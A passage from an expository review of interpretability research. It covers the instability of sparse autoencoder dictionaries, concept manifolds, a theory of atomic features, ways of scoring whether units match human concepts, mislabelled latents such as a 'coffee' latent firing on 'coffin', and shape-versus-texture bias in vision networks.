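The second row is less damaging than it looks, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36 percent of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) in a learned component. When the researchers fixed the directions or the encoder completely, both scores in the table fell clearly below those of a trained autoencoder. The tests can therefore detect a severe lack of learning, but they can't distinguish a dictionary of the right directions from one that is only partly right.

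In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. Autoencoders often had similar description scores for trained and untrained Pythia models, especially the larger ones. The scores fell to near chance when they replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time it appeared. The descriptions for the untrained models were therefore accurate, but they described properties of the text that the random weights had preserved.

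In untrained models, the typical latent responded to one or a few particular words in every layer. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. So a short, accurate description of a latent does not show that training produced it. A researcher has to compare the latent with those from an untrained copy of the network before calling it a learned feature.

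### Orientation as a continuous quantity

All these comparisons assume that each feature has one direction. But a curve's orientation is continuous, so there is no natural number of orientations for a network to represent. SIFT uses eight orientation bins and HOG uses nine, and neither is the correct number.

Suppose a layer represents a curve at angle θ by the activations (cos θ, sin θ), so the possible activations form a circle. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on it. A second run could just as well learn three latents halfway between the first three, each 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard the two runs share no latents, although both sets can reconstruct every point on the same circle.

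Enlarging the dictionary doesn't produce a natural set of angles either. With four latents, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a curve at 45 degrees activates two of them at 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41λ. With eight latents, it activates only one, for a penalty of λ, but a curve at 22.5 degrees falls between two. Each further doubling lowers the average penalty slightly. But with eight latents, matching latents from two runs can differ by at most 22.5 degrees, which gives a similarity of at least 0.92, so a simple circle can explain low agreement only if the dictionary divides it coarsely. Runs can disagree more on surfaces with more dimensions.

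Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface. They found that the days of the week form a loop, and that ages, temperatures and colours also lie on curves or curved surfaces. When they moved the activations gradually from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model uses the shape.

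An autoencoder could represent a manifold compactly, with a small group of latents that are all active together and whose activation levels give the position on it. It could also divide the manifold into pieces, each with its own latent. The five kinds of autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues tested fell between these two, using many overlapping and partly redundant latents. For calendar years, the latents represented time only as a group, with some active once every ten years, according to the year's last digit, and others covering a decade.

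The curvature makes this division into pieces possible. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single ReLU latent can pick out a group of inputs only if a flat boundary separates them from all others. If temperatures lay along a straight line, no latent could select "warm" without also selecting either "cold" or "hot". On a circle, a straight cut can separate any short arc from the rest.

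The curve detectors in InceptionV1 fit this account well, since as a curve rotates, one detector's response fades while the next one's grows. The latents that Gorton found between them may then be further points on the same circle of orientations, and calling them "missing" may reflect how the units are spaced more than the absence of separate features.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) later built a dictionary that treats such a family as a whole. It takes the layer's activations for one image and predicts them for 32 versions of that image, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. Each latent therefore has a direction for every version, and two latents belong to the same family if rotating or reflecting one gives the other. The latents fell into clear groups, such as curves and lines, most of which researchers had already identified by hand.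 The method also found that a curve detector matches itself only after a full turn, while a line detector does so after half a turn, as expected from the shapes' geometry.

### Autoencoders designed to be more stable

To address these problems, Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal autoencoders for vision models in 2025. Every direction in these autoencoders must be a weighted average of real activations. This rules out many of the directions that separate runs could otherwise learn, so their results are more similar.

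Agreement between autoencoders is weaker evidence for a unique set of features when it comes from a constraint. If every run used the same seed, for example, all the runs would agree perfectly whether or not the features were unique. Paulo and Belrose learned that Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of autoencoders, used one seed throughout. They suspect that this explains some of the agreement other researchers had found between its dictionaries.

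Matryoshka autoencoders address splitting and absorption by requiring a small group of latents to reconstruct the activations by itself, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. If the smallest group has no latent for "short", the general latent for S has to be active on that word. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, this design still recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, as did two other kinds of autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders fragmented manifolds too.

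Other researchers have dropped the assumption that each feature is a single direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes vision-model autoencoders in which each dictionary item is a block of several directions. The blocks gave more compact descriptions of the activations than single directions did, and the typical concept had two to four dimensions. One block represented faces, with the eyes and the nose in different regions.

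### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest defence of a unique set of features. It assumes that a model's activations are exact sums of features from a fixed dictionary, with at most K active at a time. It then proves, with computer-checked proofs, that no other dictionary of the same size and with the same limit can describe the activations exactly. A smaller dictionary can do so only by sometimes using at least twice as many features for one input.

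The theorem requires the features to occur in every combination of K, at sufficiently varied strengths. If a blue square has a blue strength of 1 and a square strength of 0.5, its activations are (1, 0.5). A "blue square" latent can't describe this point alone, so the autoencoder still needs two latents, as it would with separate latents for blue and square. A car's activations, by contrast, always lie on the diagonal, so one latent is enough. Under the older penalty, using the combined latent for the blue square would still reduce the penalty from 1.5λ to 1.21λ, so the theorem supports a strict limit on the number of active latents but not the original loss.

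Real autoencoders are too small to hold every feature, so Peng and colleagues also proved which features a limited one should find. Under their recovery principle, which holds under certain conditions, an autoencoder's dictionary recovers the most common features first, and a larger dictionary recovers these plus rarer ones. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its size, although dictionaries recovered many more in simulations.

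The researchers tested three predictions on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B:

- Common latents should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap. They shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions, whereas principal components shared at most 15 percent and usually none.
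- Large dictionaries should contain both broad and narrow features. Recovery of known hierarchies, such as cities within regions, was best at the two largest sizes.

The third prediction implies that a feature lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. For each beginning, the table shows the share of inputs that activated the latent for inputs starting with "a".

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
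|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" have absorbed the general one, each mixing its own direction with that of "a". Peng and colleagues compare these mixtures to molecules, which separate into atoms when the dictionary is large enough. However, the largest dictionary could also use 128 latents at a time, while the 2,048-latent dictionary could use only 32. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. The tight limit may therefore have caused the splitting more than the size did. Chanin and colleagues had found that changing the size or the limit was not enough to remove absorption, so it is unclear how widely this remedy works.

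Paulo and Belrose found 30 and 42 percent agreement between autoencoders trained with different seeds, and concluded that there was no universal set of features. Peng and colleagues found 26 to 59 percent agreement between autoencoders trained on different texts, and took it as support for a universal set. The models and matching rules differ, but the disagreement is mostly about what to compare the figures with. All of the figures are far higher than unrelated directions would produce, but far lower than they would be if the set of features were unique.

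Continuous quantities remain the hardest case for the theory. It assumes that no direction in a small group is a combination of the others, but any three directions in a plane violate this assumption. The theorem therefore can't be used to choose between the two sets of latents on the circle of orientations. Peng and colleagues reply that separate features can also trace out a curve if neighbouring ones tend to be active together. They found small groups of latents that reproduced the curved arrangement of dates and colours.

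Their reply works best if each orientation has its own dimension. The blocks of two to four dimensions in *Structuring Sparsity* favour the geometric account, at least in vision models. The evidence for the atomic theory comes from text embeddings, so the theory has not yet been tested on the curve detectors that prompted the search for missing features.

### Whether the features or the tool is unstable

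Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data had a definite list of features, but most of the autoencoders failed to find it. Unstable results therefore don't by themselves show that a network lacks features, or that its features have no short description. Sparse autoencoders have two faults of their own: their sparsity penalty rewards combinations that aren't features, and training can settle on many different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

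Some of the instability counts against the idea that a feature is a single direction. If the same few dimensions recur under every seed while the directions within them change, better training may never produce a unique list of directions, because the network may not have one. People can still describe what those dimensions represent. "The orientation of a curve" is as short as "a curve facing up and to the left", and it predicts the behaviour of the whole family of curve features.

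The original reply to polysemantic units is therefore partly right. Directions can separate features that units mix, but one dictionary can't establish how many features a layer has or where one ends and the next begins. For InceptionV1, a researcher could retrain the autoencoder with several seeds. If the individual curve detectors had different angles each time but still covered the same circle of orientations, orientation would be the better candidate for a learned feature. If the detectors had the same angles each time, and the dictionaries had no built-in reason to agree, the case that the network has separate features at those angles would be much stronger.

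## How well learned features match lists of human concepts

A sparse autoencoder can separate features that a single unit mixes, but it doesn't name them. Someone still has to decide whether a unit or latent matches a concept such as "dog" or "striped breast", and how closely it must match. Estimating what share of a network's features people can name also requires scoring every unit the same way.

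Researchers have compared where units activate with labelled parts of images, asked people to predict what activates a unit, and trained probes to detect concepts from the activations of a whole layer. A feature can match a human concept by one of these tests but not by another.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a widely used overlap score in *Network Dissection*. They assembled images that people had labelled with about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit in a convolutional network, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. They then enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image to find which pixels the unit picks out. The match between unit k and concept c is their intersection over union:

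IoU(k, c) = |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

Here Mₖ is the set of pixels that the unit picks out across all the images, and L_c is the set people labelled with the concept. Suppose a unit picks out 400 pixels, people labelled 1,000 pixels "dog", and 300 pixels are in both sets. The union has 400 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,100 pixels, so the score is 300/1,100 ≈ 0.27. If people labelled 2,500 pixels "animal" and the unit picks out 350 of them, the score for "animal" is 350/2,550 ≈ 0.14. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, which here is "dog".

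Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This is a low bar. If a unit and a concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. But a much higher bar would exclude good detectors of common things. Because each unit picks out only 0.5 percent of positions, a unit that responds only to sky can't score above 0.05 if sky covers 10 percent of all pixels. The score also depends only on the strongest 0.5 percent of a unit's responses.

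The researchers used the score to test whether individual units match concepts better than random directions do. They rotated the axes of AlexNet's fifth layer at random, so that each new axis mixed all the old units. A rotation loses no information, but the new axes matched far fewer distinct concepts than the units had. Units are therefore a better place to look for nameable features than random directions, perhaps because a ReLU acts on each unit separately. Some other set of directions could still match more concepts than the units do.

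### Asking people to predict a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a test that doesn't require a list of concepts. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The participant then decides which of two new images activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested 767 units from nine image classifiers, with about 30 people judging each. They chose the units at random, so their results are more representative of typical units than those of the curve detector studies.

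People chose correctly about 80 percent of the time when the examples were photographs, and the figure was similar for all nine networks. They did worse with synthesised images, like those researchers used to study curve detectors.

If people fully understood some units and guessed on the rest, an accuracy of 80 percent means they understood 60 percent of the units, because they would guess correctly on half of the remaining 40 percent. They could also have partly understood all of them. Participants may also be able to choose correctly without naming anything, just by noticing that one image is greener than the other.

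The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. People did no better on the larger or newer networks, even though larger networks could be expected to have clearer units, since having more units reduces the need to store several features in each. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

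These results came from an easy version of the task, in which one of the two new images was among the most activating in the whole collection and the other was among the least. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile, and it dropped further at the 95th. With synthesised examples, accuracy fell almost to chance. The units that people understood best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

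Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the most extreme images formed a separate group, which could have made the examples irrelevant to the new images. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. What people learn from a unit's strongest examples therefore seems to apply mainly to those examples. Similarly, in InceptionV1, "curve detector" described a unit's strong activations better than its weak ones. A name that works only for the top 1 percent of images doesn't predict a feature's behaviour well enough to make the feature nameable.

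### Replacing the people with an image model

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The program compares both new images with the two sets of examples. A unit scores highly if the strongly activating image clearly resembles the strongly activating examples.

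For individual units, the correlation between this score and people's accuracy was 0.80, close to the highest value possible given the noise in the human answers. The researchers also used the score to pick units that people had not yet judged. In two networks, people did better on the highest-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the lowest-scoring units.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50, its score jumped during the first pass through the images and then declined slowly as accuracy rose. More accurate networks may use more features that people can't recognise, or they may mix a larger number of recognisable features in each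 unit. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it is calculated for one unit at a time.

The ResNet-50 scored well above chance before any training. Units with random weights respond somewhat differently to different colours and textures, so images that activate the same unit can look alike. Some of a trained unit's score may therefore not come from what the network learned.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for directions that are clearer than units. They clustered an early layer's activations and treated each cluster's centre as a direction. For each unit and direction, they measured how similar its five most activating images were to one another. The cluster directions scored higher than both the units and directions from a sparse autoencoder. Adding two units usually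 lowered the score, but some pairs scored higher than either unit alone, as one would expect if a feature is spread over several units.

Klindt and colleagues scored these directions with a similarity measure, without asking people to judge them. They had checked the measure only against earlier human answers about units, and its agreement with those answers was at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clustering also has a built-in advantage on such a score because it groups images that the network already treats as alike. The directions scored higher than the units even in untrained networks, so the improvement is weak evidence that training had stored nameable features across several units.

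### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe searches a whole layer for one concept. It usually computes

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

where a₁ to aₙ are the layer's activations and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training sets the weights, which define a direction, so the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which units matter. Researchers have read many concepts this way, including some from networks that play chess.

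The network that adds three numbers showed that a layer can hold information that nothing later uses. A probe can also succeed when the layer has no feature for the concept. Suppose the output layer of a network that classifies digits has one unit per digit, and the unit for the digit in the image is 1 while the rest are 0. A probe with weights of 1 on the units for 0, 6, 8 and 9, and 0 on the others, correctly reports whether an ordinary digit contains a loop. The probe has learned which digits have loops, but the network may never have detected a loop.

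Testing the probe on new images from the same collection won't show whether it detects loops or only the digits that usually have them, because the same digits have loops there too. The researcher needs images in which the digit doesn't predict the loop. If the probe relies on the digit, it will indicate a loop in a 9 drawn with a gap, provided the network still classifies the image as a 9. It will also miss a loop at the lower left of a 2.

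Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the layer contains information about loops. Testing whether the network uses that information requires an intervention, as it did with the adding network.

### Testing autoencoder latents on edited images

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the image representations of CLIP and DINOv2. They scored the autoencoders' latents against human labels for 312 bird attributes, such as bill shape, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They then checked the matches with edited images.

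They treated each latent as either on or off for an image and measured its match with a label by the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of images where the latent is on and the label is present, FP the number where only the latent is on, and FN the number where only the label is present. Suppose 100 images show birds with striped breasts, and a latent is on for 60 of them and for 40 images of other birds. Its F1 score is 120/(120 + 40 + 40) = 0.6. The intersection over union for the same images is 60/140 = 0.43. The two scores always rank candidates in the same order. Here both are calculated over whole images instead of pixels.

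Because autoencoders can split one concept between several latents, Klotz and colleagues also matched labels to groups of up to three latents. A group counts as on if any of its latents is on. If a second latent covers 30 of the 40 missed birds and adds 10 false alarms, the score rises to 180/(180 + 50 + 10) = 0.75. In their experiments, groups consistently matched better than single latents.

A larger dictionary is more likely to match a label by chance. An untrained autoencoder's scores rose steadily as its dictionary grew, so the researchers subtracted them from the trained autoencoders' scores. For one kind of autoencoder trained on everyday scenes, groups of up to ten latents scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline with a dictionary of 256 latents and 0.40 above it with 2,048. Scores for bird attributes were notably lower.

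The researchers also trained probes on the same image representations, and the probes matched the labels much better than any of the autoencoders. Probes have the advantage of learning from the labels and being able to combine every number in the representation. The gap shows that a few latents carry only part of the available information about the attributes. It doesn't show whether the autoencoders missed real features or the probes relied on correlations, as the loop probe does.

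To find out whether matched latents respond to the right thing, the researchers used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In one pair, a bird's solid breast becomes spotted. In another, an umbrella disappears from a scene. After checking for failed edits, they kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The latents for "spotted" should turn on after the first edit and those for "solid" should turn off, so the score is

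score = Δ_added − Δ_removed

Each Δ is the average change over all pairs, counting +1 when a matched group turns on and −1 when it turns off. If the groups for added attributes turn on in 30 of 100 pairs and off in 5, Δ_added is 0.25. If the groups for removed attributes turn off in 25 pairs and on in 5, Δ_removed is −0.20. The score is then 0.45 out of a possible 2.

This score was near zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations. By contrast, an existing measure based on whether the images that most strongly activate a latent resemble one another hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

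A good match with the labels did not guarantee a good response to the edits. In Top-K autoencoders trained on CLIP's representations of birds, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. One latent in the scene data shows how this can happen. It was the best match for "sports ball", and the four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The latent probably responds to tennis, which usually involves a ball, rather than to the ball itself.

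The edits also switched on or off groups matched to attributes that should have stayed the same, in 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but some of the measured response could still come from side effects of the editing.

The labels have faults too. For "orange upperparts", three of the four most strongly activating images showed birds that were orange underneath, so the latents seemed to detect orange wherever it appeared. These latents are easy to name, but they score poorly because the labels on the list are more specific.

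### Scoring a written description

Instead of matching latents to a list, a researcher can have a language model describe each one and then test the description. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this method to images:

1. They divide each image into 16 patches, and a captioning model describes each patch in words.
2. A language model receives the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a latent, and writes a one-sentence description.
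3. The model uses that description to predict the latent's activation for every patch of ten more images, five that strongly activate it and five chosen at random.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The researchers tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection, using 200 of the most active latents in each. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. To check that the captions mattered, the researchers shuffled them for one combination, and its score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. In the same setting, the units of the vision model's final layer scored 0.28 without an autoencoder. In an early layer, latents and units both scored 0.30, although many of those units gave no usable result.

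A low score could mean that a latent has no short description or that the captions left out what the latent responds to. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell which.

A language model and 16 people predicted the activations of two latents, one for branches and one for water. The language model's predictions had correlations of 0.66 and 0.88 with the actual activations, while the people's correlations averaged 0.51 and 0.63. People and the language model tended to find the same images difficult, with a correlation of 0.62, but only 14 images were usable and the plausible range is 0.13 to 0.87. Both latents also have obvious names, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people would predict a typical latent.

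Measures of interpretability gave conflicting results about which features were clearer. The images that most strongly activated each of the vision model's own units were more alike than those for each of the autoencoders' latents, but in most layers the latents had better descriptions. Across the 27 combinations, neither measure correlated strongly with the other or with any of the remaining measures. Whether autoencoders make a vision model easier to understand therefore depends partly on which measure a researcher reports.

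A description can also be mistaken despite a fairly high score. The language model described one latent as responding to green vegetation, and the description scored 0.76. But the evidence included a patch of blue and white sky, which activated the latent at 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, as strongly as one of the leaves did. A correlation of 0.76 leaves 42 percent of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.76²), so the latent could easily respond to something else that the description omits.

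### When the coffee label covers coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined similar descriptions for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 latents per layer. They chose their examples by hand, so the results show how labels can fail but not how often. Some labels matched their latents well. For example, one latent for coffee and related terms was active on those terms in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model write about coffee.

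Another latent, labeled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent's effect on the output therefore fits the letters "coff" better than it fits the label.

Other labels failed in different ways:

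- A latent for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on a photographer's exposure settings.
- A latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" by itself.
- A latent for discussions of climate change was active on 96.67 percent of all tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes.

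The first two latents may still be nameable. "The word 'exposure'" and "something to drink" are shorter than the original labels and fit the examples better. The climate label is worse, because no topic is present in nearly every word.

The labels also often failed to distinguish similar latents. For each of five coffee-related latents in one layer, the researchers listed ten words or phrases that fitted its description especially well. Only two of the five lists activated the intended latent more than the other four.

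The coffee label probably survived because the language model wrote it from samples of ordinary text, where "coff" appears much more often in "coffee" than in "coffin". Fresh samples would have the same imbalance, so the label could also pass a test on them. Only a deliberate near miss such as "coffin" can separate the two explanations, as the 9 with a gap in its loop did.

### How lists and labellers bias the count

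Matching features against a fixed list of concepts misses those that nobody anticipated. High-low frequency detectors are easy to describe, but nobody would have put "fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other" on a list of objects, parts and materials. Network Dissection would leave such a unit unlabeled, or label it with something that often appears at a blurred boundary. Klotz and colleagues note that their method can't match a concept that is absent from the annotations, and suggest that some unmatched latents represent backgrounds or low-level patterns. The number of unmatched features therefore doesn't show how many lack a short description, because it also includes features that could be described but weren't on the list.

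A lenient labelling method makes the opposite error and assigns names too readily. With about 1,200 concepts and a match threshold of 0.04, a unit has many chances to match something. A language model used as the labeller can choose any phrase, and it will produce one even if the latent has no consistent meaning. Even a correct name is not evidence that the network learned the feature, as the tests on untrained language models showed.

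Making the list longer reduces the first bias but increases the second, because each added concept could match a feature by accident. Researchers can get better protection from a harder test, one that subtracts the score of an untrained network, includes inputs that activate the feature only moderately, and adds near misses that the proposed name should exclude. No study described here applied all three checks to a random sample of units or latents, so the share of learned features that people can name remains unknown.

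## Experiments on which image cues networks rely on

Labelling a unit correctly doesn't establish how much it affects the network's answer, so behavioural experiments examine the answers directly. A researcher changes one property of an image, such as its outline or colours, and records whether the network still names the right category. The same test can be given to people and to commercial models whose activations outsiders can't inspect. The results can show that a cue is enough for recognition, or that removing it reduces accuracy only slightly, but they don't identify the units or directions involved.

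### Shape against texture

A common view was that networks assemble edges and curves into the shapes of objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images with style transfer, which redraws one image using the surface patterns of another.

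People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of 16 categories. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. The shape bias is

shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T is the number that match the texture. Other answers don't count.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
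| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The researchers used only objects and textures that all four networks could classify when shown separately, so the networks could recognise both cues. Even GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which has well-studied curve detectors, gave the texture's category in more than two thirds of these answers.

The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. That result is harder to interpret, because the networks had trained only on photographs and might have done badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture. Geirhos and colleagues relied on the conflict images because those look more like photographs.

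### Recognition from small patches

A network can classify most ImageNet photographs without using the overall shape of anything. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, demonstrated this with BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that process an image in small square patches:

1. The network computes 2,048 features for each patch.
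2. A linear classifier converts these features into a score for every category.
3. The network averages each category's scores over all the patches and gives the category with the highest average as its answer.

As with bags of visual words, the averaging discards each patch's position. If each wheel adds 3 to the total for "bicycle" and the frame adds 2, an image of a bicycle scores 8, while an image of five loose wheels scores 15.

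Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on a stylized copy of it, in which they had replaced the texture of each photograph with the style of a random painting. The table shows how often each network's top five answers included the correct category when the network was trained and tested on the same collection.

| Network | Patch width | ImageNet | Stylized copy |
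|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Brendel and Bethge's own ImageNet figures for the two larger patch sizes are slightly higher, at 80.5 and 87.6 percent. Patches 17 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, were enough to match AlexNet. Earlier systems that counted hand-designed local features had reached at most about 75 percent, so learning better local features improved accuracy considerably, even without using their arrangement. Small patches were far less useful on the stylized copy, where surface patterns no longer helped.

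Some of the highest-scoring patches are easy to describe but show features an engineer would be unlikely to choose. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

BagNets show that small image patches are enough to classify many ImageNet images, but ordinary networks might still work differently. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images to destroy overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent. VGG-16 also combined evidence from parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart almost by simple addition, as a BagNet does. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts, so BagNets are a poorer model of them.

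### How training changes the bias

If small patches are enough for a task, training is unlikely to favour overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by training a ResNet-50 on the stylized copy of ImageNet. Its shape bias was 81 percent, compared with 22 percent for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. A convolutional network therefore doesn't have to rely on texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that the training objective and the way engineers alter the training images matter more than the architecture.

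Training can also raise the shape bias without paintings. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human eyesight by training networks on images that were blurred, low in contrast and weakly coloured at first, then gradually became as clear as an adult would see them. The shape bias reached 90 percent, compared with 34 percent for an ordinary network with the same architecture and the same 1.5 million training photographs. A milder version reached 70 percent and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0 percent compared with 63.0.

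Contrast mattered more than blur, which earlier researchers had concentrated on. In a smaller experiment, developing only the contrast of the images produced a shape bias of 73 percent, while developing only their sharpness produced 41 percent.

### Higher shape bias without better shape recognition

Because shape bias is a ratio, it can rise when a network gets worse at using texture. Suppose a network matches the shape in 20 of 100 images and the texture in 60, giving it a shape bias of 25 percent. If its texture matches fall to 20, its shape bias doubles to 50 percent, although it recognises no more shapes.

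*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed for about one pair in 81.

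ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.7 percent of pairs and BagNets on 1.4 to 5.5 percent. Training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The jump in shape bias from 22 to 81 percent in the earlier experiment may therefore come mostly from the network relying less on texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to the conflict images. The "texture" often contained recognisable pieces of an object, such as parts of a clock, and covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which could have biased them towards shape.

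Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the squares. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping the main edges. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Change to the image | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
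|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 3 by 3 grid | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Shuffled 6 by 6 grid | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Smoothed texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| No colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

They concluded that the older network relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, and not on texture. But the comparison is uneven because, by their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet.

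The two accounts are closer than they appear from their titles. Geirhos and colleagues counted a surface covered with many small bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that older networks recognise objects largely from small details.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture a conflict image contained. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then built a test from clearer images that each show only one of the two cues. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the conflict images to 0.49 on the new test, which is almost no preference. But the new test measures how well a network can use each cue separately, not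 which cue it relies on when the two conflict.

### Shape information behind a texture answer

A network that answers "elephant" for the cat with elephant skin may still represent the cat's shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found shape information in the layers before the classifier of texture-biased networks. This information can be readable but have little effect on the answer, like the partial sum in the network that adds three numbers.

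Their own experiments used vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes its output to a language model. By changing only the wording of the question, they moved one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 percent with little effect on accuracy. The encoder received the same images each time, so its output must have contained both cues. Most of the models they tested also had a different shape bias from their encoder, though the difference was often small.

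Instructions similarly change people's answers. When Geirhos and colleagues asked people to ignore shape and name the texture, participants' shape bias fell from 96 to about 70 percent. A single shape-bias score therefore describes how a person or network answers a particular question, and is weak evidence about which features that person or network has available.

### Patterns too faint for people to notice

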